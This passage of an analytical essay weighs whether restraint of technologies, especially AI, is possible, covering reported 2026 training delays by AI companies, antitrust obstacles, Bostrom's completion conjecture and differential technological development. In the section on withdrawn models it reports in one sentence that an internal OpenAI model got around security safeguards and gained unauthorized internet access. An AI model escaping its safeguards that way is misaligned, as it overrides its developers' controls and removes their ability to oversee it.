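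Both cases are consistent with Barnett and colleagues' rule. Geoengineering would cool a country's rivals as well, so it gives nobody a competitive advantage. Challenge trials are closer to a counterexample, since a country that vaccinated its people a month early could have reopened its economy first. But ordinary trials were a good substitute, and a month's lead is not an overwhelming advantage.

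Korzekwa's own main doubt is that the companies and officials who made the decisions may have had only a small share of the benefit to lose, and so little temptation to resist. A vaccine company can't collect the value of the lives it saves, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air for everyone. He expects AI developers to be able to keep more of the value they create, which should make AI harder to refuse.

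AI is also harder to police than nuclear power. A nuclear plant is easy to recognize even during construction, but a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Most risks of nuclear power grow with the number of plants, so a country that stops half of them avoids about half the risk, but if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, stopping half the developers might not help much. On the other hand, Korzekwa thinks the public is ready to support definite limits on AI, and that norms could become as strong for AI as for reactors.

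Maas has a much longer list than AI Impacts, with about 160 candidates. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argued that history contains a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. He warned that many of the candidates needed much more analysis, and they do, because a technology can also fail without anyone restraining it. Early electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars at least partly because their batteries were poor. But even if only a tenth of the list turned out to be real restraint, anyone who claims that restraint never works would have to explain about 16 cases.

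Governments have neglected molecular manufacturing rather than refused it, but a working factory could start a race. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a possible future in which Japan takes the lead, Europe and the United States rush to catch up, and armies start secret programmes.

A paper in the Foresight Institute's archives considers treaties with inspections for this situation. It says they would need unprecedented cooperation and would be "prone to collapse" if countries kept threatening one another. Self-copying factories would make inspection especially hard. If hidden equipment could double every few days or weeks, inspectors would have to find it almost immediately, so d in the treaty game would be low.

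### A six-week delay

AI companies tried several kinds of restraint in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do. He considered this the most important step for checking whether companies kept their promises, and committed Anthropic to it immediately. In terms of the treaty game, he was trying to raise d.

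In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

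The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates this (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods, and a better-prepared run in January makes up most of the lost time.

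Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggested that Congress require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

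In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait before using each new model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 30 percent faster than the last. In 60 days with the old model, a company does work that would have taken 46 days with the new one, so it loses 14 days. At that rate, it would take about nine generations of models to lose 126 days.

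These forecasts come from a single model of AI progress, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. But they suggest that a company can hold back visibly and expensively without delaying AI progress much. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promise falls far short of what the danger requires. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and wants the driver to stop.

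Investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may just have noticed how short the delay was. They may also have thought that a law slowing everyone down would suit a company already ahead. Karpf (2026) had raised a similar point in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he wrote that he didn't think the company in the lead should decide how fast everyone goes. He did agree with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and wrote that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

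### Withdrawn models and a lawsuit

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

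This was a real refusal of a product that customers would probably have paid for. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers had to wait only a month or so longer for a better model. A company gives up fairly little by refusing a particular model when it expects to have another soon. Such refusals give safety tests some force, since a model that fails them may never go on sale, but they are very little evidence about whether anyone would refuse the technology itself.

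Competition law can make it harder for companies to slow down together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to allow talks about safety, and written that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

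Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back, because such agreements usually hurt customers. In the game between two companies, the law therefore helps keep them in the outcome where both build. Nobody yet knows whether the suit will succeed, and it doesn't show that a joint slowdown is impossible, but it does make private agreements riskier. That leaves legislation as the safer route, since a law that requires every company to wait 60 days doesn't depend on an agreement between them.

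The US government has already shown it can take a profitable model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

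Anthropic had its models back on the market on 1 July, 19 days later. The order shows that a government can make a leading developer comply quickly, so weak enforcement isn't the main obstacle to restraint inside the United States. It also shows that the government was willing to do without the models only briefly. To keep them off the market for years, an official would have had to justify their absence to businesses and the armed forces while Chinese developers were, by Amodei's estimate, at most 6 to 12 months behind.

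Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This is much the same as keeping the treaty in the two-country game and building only if the other side cheats. It would need inspections good enough to detect a secret project. The two governments have so far taken a much smaller step. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may help each country learn about the other's accidents but doesn't let inspectors into data centres.

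## If a technology will come anyway, do choices about it matter?

The claim that AI will come anyway can mean several things, and even if the most careful version is true, people still have a great deal to decide. Someone who believes the claim may see no point in delays like those of 2026, when the AI companies held back particular models by weeks or months.

### Bostrom's conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) called his version the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

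A capability is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean by air, and several technologies may provide it. A technology is possible if physical laws and the available materials allow it. We therefore can't tell from the conjecture whether molecular manufacturing is possible. Even if it is, people might get cheap and precise manufacturing in some other way and never build Drexler's factory.

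EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out the words "important" and "basic". In its version, people obtain every capability that physics allows. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development* that nobody could build every possible machine, because the number of designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, while the reachable universe has finite resources. For example, the possible proteins 100 amino acids long far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. But Sandberg considers this objection uninteresting, because he thinks what matters is whether people could make any particular machine if they wanted it.

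The condition is about research as a whole. Human extinction would end it, and so might a very stable government that used surveillance to keep society as it was. A ban on one technology wouldn't be enough, because other research would continue and, Bostrom claims, eventually make up for the ban.

He gives two ways he could be wrong. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that people could never do it. Or they might be able to develop it but never do so, even though they continued other research. Drexler's factory could be an example of either. There may be no sequence of tools that leads to it from today's microscopes, or there may be one that nobody follows.

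### Why neglected technologies get easier

Bostrom expects people to reach neglected capabilities eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route very easy. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. The piles rise first where people pour, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

Suppose a capability would cost $100 billion to develop today, and general progress cuts that cost by 10 percent a year without anyone working on it directly. After about 110 years it would cost $1 million, which one rich enthusiast might pay. If the cost fell by only 3 percent a year, reaching $1 million would take about 380 years.

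Sandberg mentions the mechanical calculators that Charles Babbage began planning in the 1820s. Babbage never finished one, although the metalworkers of his time could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The Science Museum in London completed most of one in 1991. By then electronic computers had made it useless for calculation, so there was no commercial or military demand for it.

The conjecture therefore doesn't depend on economic pressure in the way Drexler's argument does. Drexler needed each step to reward whoever took it. Bostrom needs only for research in general to continue and for somebody, eventually, to bother. (Economic pressure may still pay for much of the general research.)

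His reasoning is weakest where progress in other fields doesn't help. If part of the $100 billion is a cost that never falls, no enthusiast will ever be able to pay it. Chipmakers have spent enormous sums on precision, but their tools have been of limited use for building with molecules. Better microscopes have helped much more. The technology may still arrive eventually, but these cases suggest that progress doesn't spread evenly between fields.

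The conjecture is also much weaker than Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. Bostrom allows that in a rerun of history, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time and place, or not at all. He leaves open when people gain capabilities, which ones they gain first, who controls them, and whether anyone uses them.

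The date a technology arrives can alone vary by centuries. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, suggests hot-air balloons as an example. People apparently flew paper lanterns on the same principle before AD 200, but no balloon carried a person until 1783.

People may also not want a capability once they have it. According to Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, the German post office demonstrated video telephones in 1938. AT&T put a commercial version into New York phone booths after the 1964 World's Fair, but dropped it ten years later, having had only about 500 subscribers at its peak. Video calls are common now, so Kelly can reasonably call them inevitable over 50 years, but a forecaster in 1964 who expected them to become common within 20 years would have been badly wrong.

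### Getting the protection first

If people can change the order in which technologies arrive, they can try to get the protective ones first. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) called this differential technological development. He wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he thought people could affect how fast each technology developed, so they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that reduce the danger.

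Drexler had proposed much the same in 1986. He wanted "active shields", molecular machines that would fight dangerous self-copying machines much as an immune system fights germs. Building them would also require assemblers, so the shields couldn't be ready before the technology that made them necessary. But careful developers could finish the designs beforehand, and a lead of a few years would give them time to build the shields.

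Quantum computers are a clearer example. Sandberg writes that a fully developed one could break nearly all current encryption, and that organisations such as Google are trying to introduce new encryption that would withstand it. Suppose the computer arrives in 2040 and the world needs ten years to switch. If the new encryption is ready in 2030, people finish switching just in time. If it is ready in 2045, they don't finish until 2055, and for up to 15 years the computer's owner can read other countries' military plans and private messages. In both cases the world has the same two technologies by 2060, but in the second a government might have used that time to win a war.

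Even the better order protects only partially. A spy could record a message in 2029 and decrypt it in 2040, so anything that has to stay secret for longer than 11 years is already at risk.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) write that the policy requires people to foresee a technology's effects and be able to change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Quantum computing's effect on encryption was unusually easy to foresee, because the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could break common codes, long before anyone could build one large enough.

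Other effects are much harder to foresee. In the 1960s, according to Sandberg, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.

### Which technology is the protective one?

Even when everyone knows what a technology does, it can be hard to say whether it is protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed. A country with such a shield may be more willing to attack first because it no longer fears retaliation. The same would be true of Drexler's active shields if only one country had them.

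The dispute matters most for superintelligence, an AI far better than the best human minds in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology because, if it went well, it might remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence.

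Suppose nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 20 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If superintelligence comes first and completely removes the risk from nanotechnology, the chance is 80 percent.

That advantage disappears if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence from 20 to 28 percent, and any further increase makes hurrying a mistake. Nielsen also points out that superintelligence might help people attack with nanotechnology more than it helps them defend against it. He suspects that few people now would count work on superintelligence as protective, and thinks this may partly reflect which danger people happen to worry about.

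AI is much further along than molecular manufacturing, so the two technologies have so far followed the order Bostrom preferred, although nobody arranged it. The more practical question now is whether people will develop reliable ways to control powerful AI before they build it.

### "The only real choice"

Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, argue that AI that fully replaces workers is inevitable, so "the only real choice" is whether to hasten it or wait for others to begin.

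This doesn't follow from inevitability alone, since death is inevitable and that isn't a reason to hasten it. The argument also leaves out the option of slowing automation, although the essay accepts elsewhere that people can delay a technology.

To conclude that people should hasten automation, they also have to show that it is desirable. They argue for this separately, listing material abundance, cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They expect these benefits to far exceed the costs, but the only cost they discuss is human labour losing its relevance. A reader could accept their whole argument for inevitability, expect full automation to be a disaster, and conclude that people should delay it for as long as possible.

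Engineers who accept their invitation to join the company can bring the cures sooner only if the date isn't fixed. In that case, other people may be able to push it back.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now treats the date of superintelligence as a real choice. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

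A rough calculation shows how delay can still make sense on this view. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year then improves existing people's chance of survival if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety research might do that easily at first and less easily later, which would favour a short wait over a long one. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that, for many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

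Counting future generations would change the calculation greatly. A catastrophe would prevent them from ever living, whereas a few years' delay would make very little difference to most of them. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still read the paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

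### "Someone else would do it"

People can also use inevitability as an excuse. A researcher asked to work on something dangerous may say that someone else would do it if she refused.

*Differential technological development*, a forum post, quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on this question. Bostrom noticed that scientists often call it futile to cut their funding because others will do the research anyway, but rarely tell a government that extra funding is futile for the same reason. Self-interest may explain this, but Bostrom also offers a less cynical explanation. If a technology brings its inventor a small benefit and the world a larger harm, and the harm will happen whatever the inventor does, even an unselfish person might as well take the benefit.

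But the harm is rarely certain. If someone else has a chance q of developing the technology, the researcher adds an expected harm of (1 − q) × H by going ahead. She does more good than harm only if

B > (1 − q) × H

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, she has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that someone else would do it. If she is only 90 percent sure, the harm she should expect to add is 100 times the benefit.

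She may have good reason to be quite sure if many others could do the work. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning groups decide separately whether to do something risky, and one group's misjudgment is enough to make it happen. If each group has a 5 percent chance of going ahead by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent with ten groups and over 99 percent with 100.

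Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, but each is much more likely to go ahead. If five rivals each had a 75 percent chance of doing so and decided independently, q, the chance that at least one goes ahead, would be 99.9 percent. But their decisions aren't independent, because one law or one frightening accident could stop all of them. If there is a 5 percent chance that all of them are stopped, q can't be higher than 95 percent, and the excuse that someone else would do it anyway fails for any harm more than 20 times the benefit.

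Even if someone else is certain to do the work a researcher refuses, they may take longer to finish it. If the refusal delays a dangerous technology by two years, others have two more years to prepare a defence.

The same argument also weakens the case for working on something good. If someone else would have found a cure a year later, the discoverer's contribution is one year of its benefits. Likewise, if automation is coming anyway, hastening it brings only the benefits and harms of having it sooner, so Barnett and colleagues can't count all its benefits as a reason to hasten it while dismissing its harms as inevitable.

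A better reason to take part is that someone else would do it worse. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states building AI first is an example. Suppose a company would build a powerful AI with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a more careful newcomer could build it with a 10 percent risk. If the newcomer's arrival makes the first company hurry, that company's risk might rise to 20 percent. If both are then equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is still 15 percent. The newcomer makes the world safer only if it is more likely than its rival to finish first, or if it makes the rival more careful, for example by sharing its safety methods or supporting laws that bind them both.
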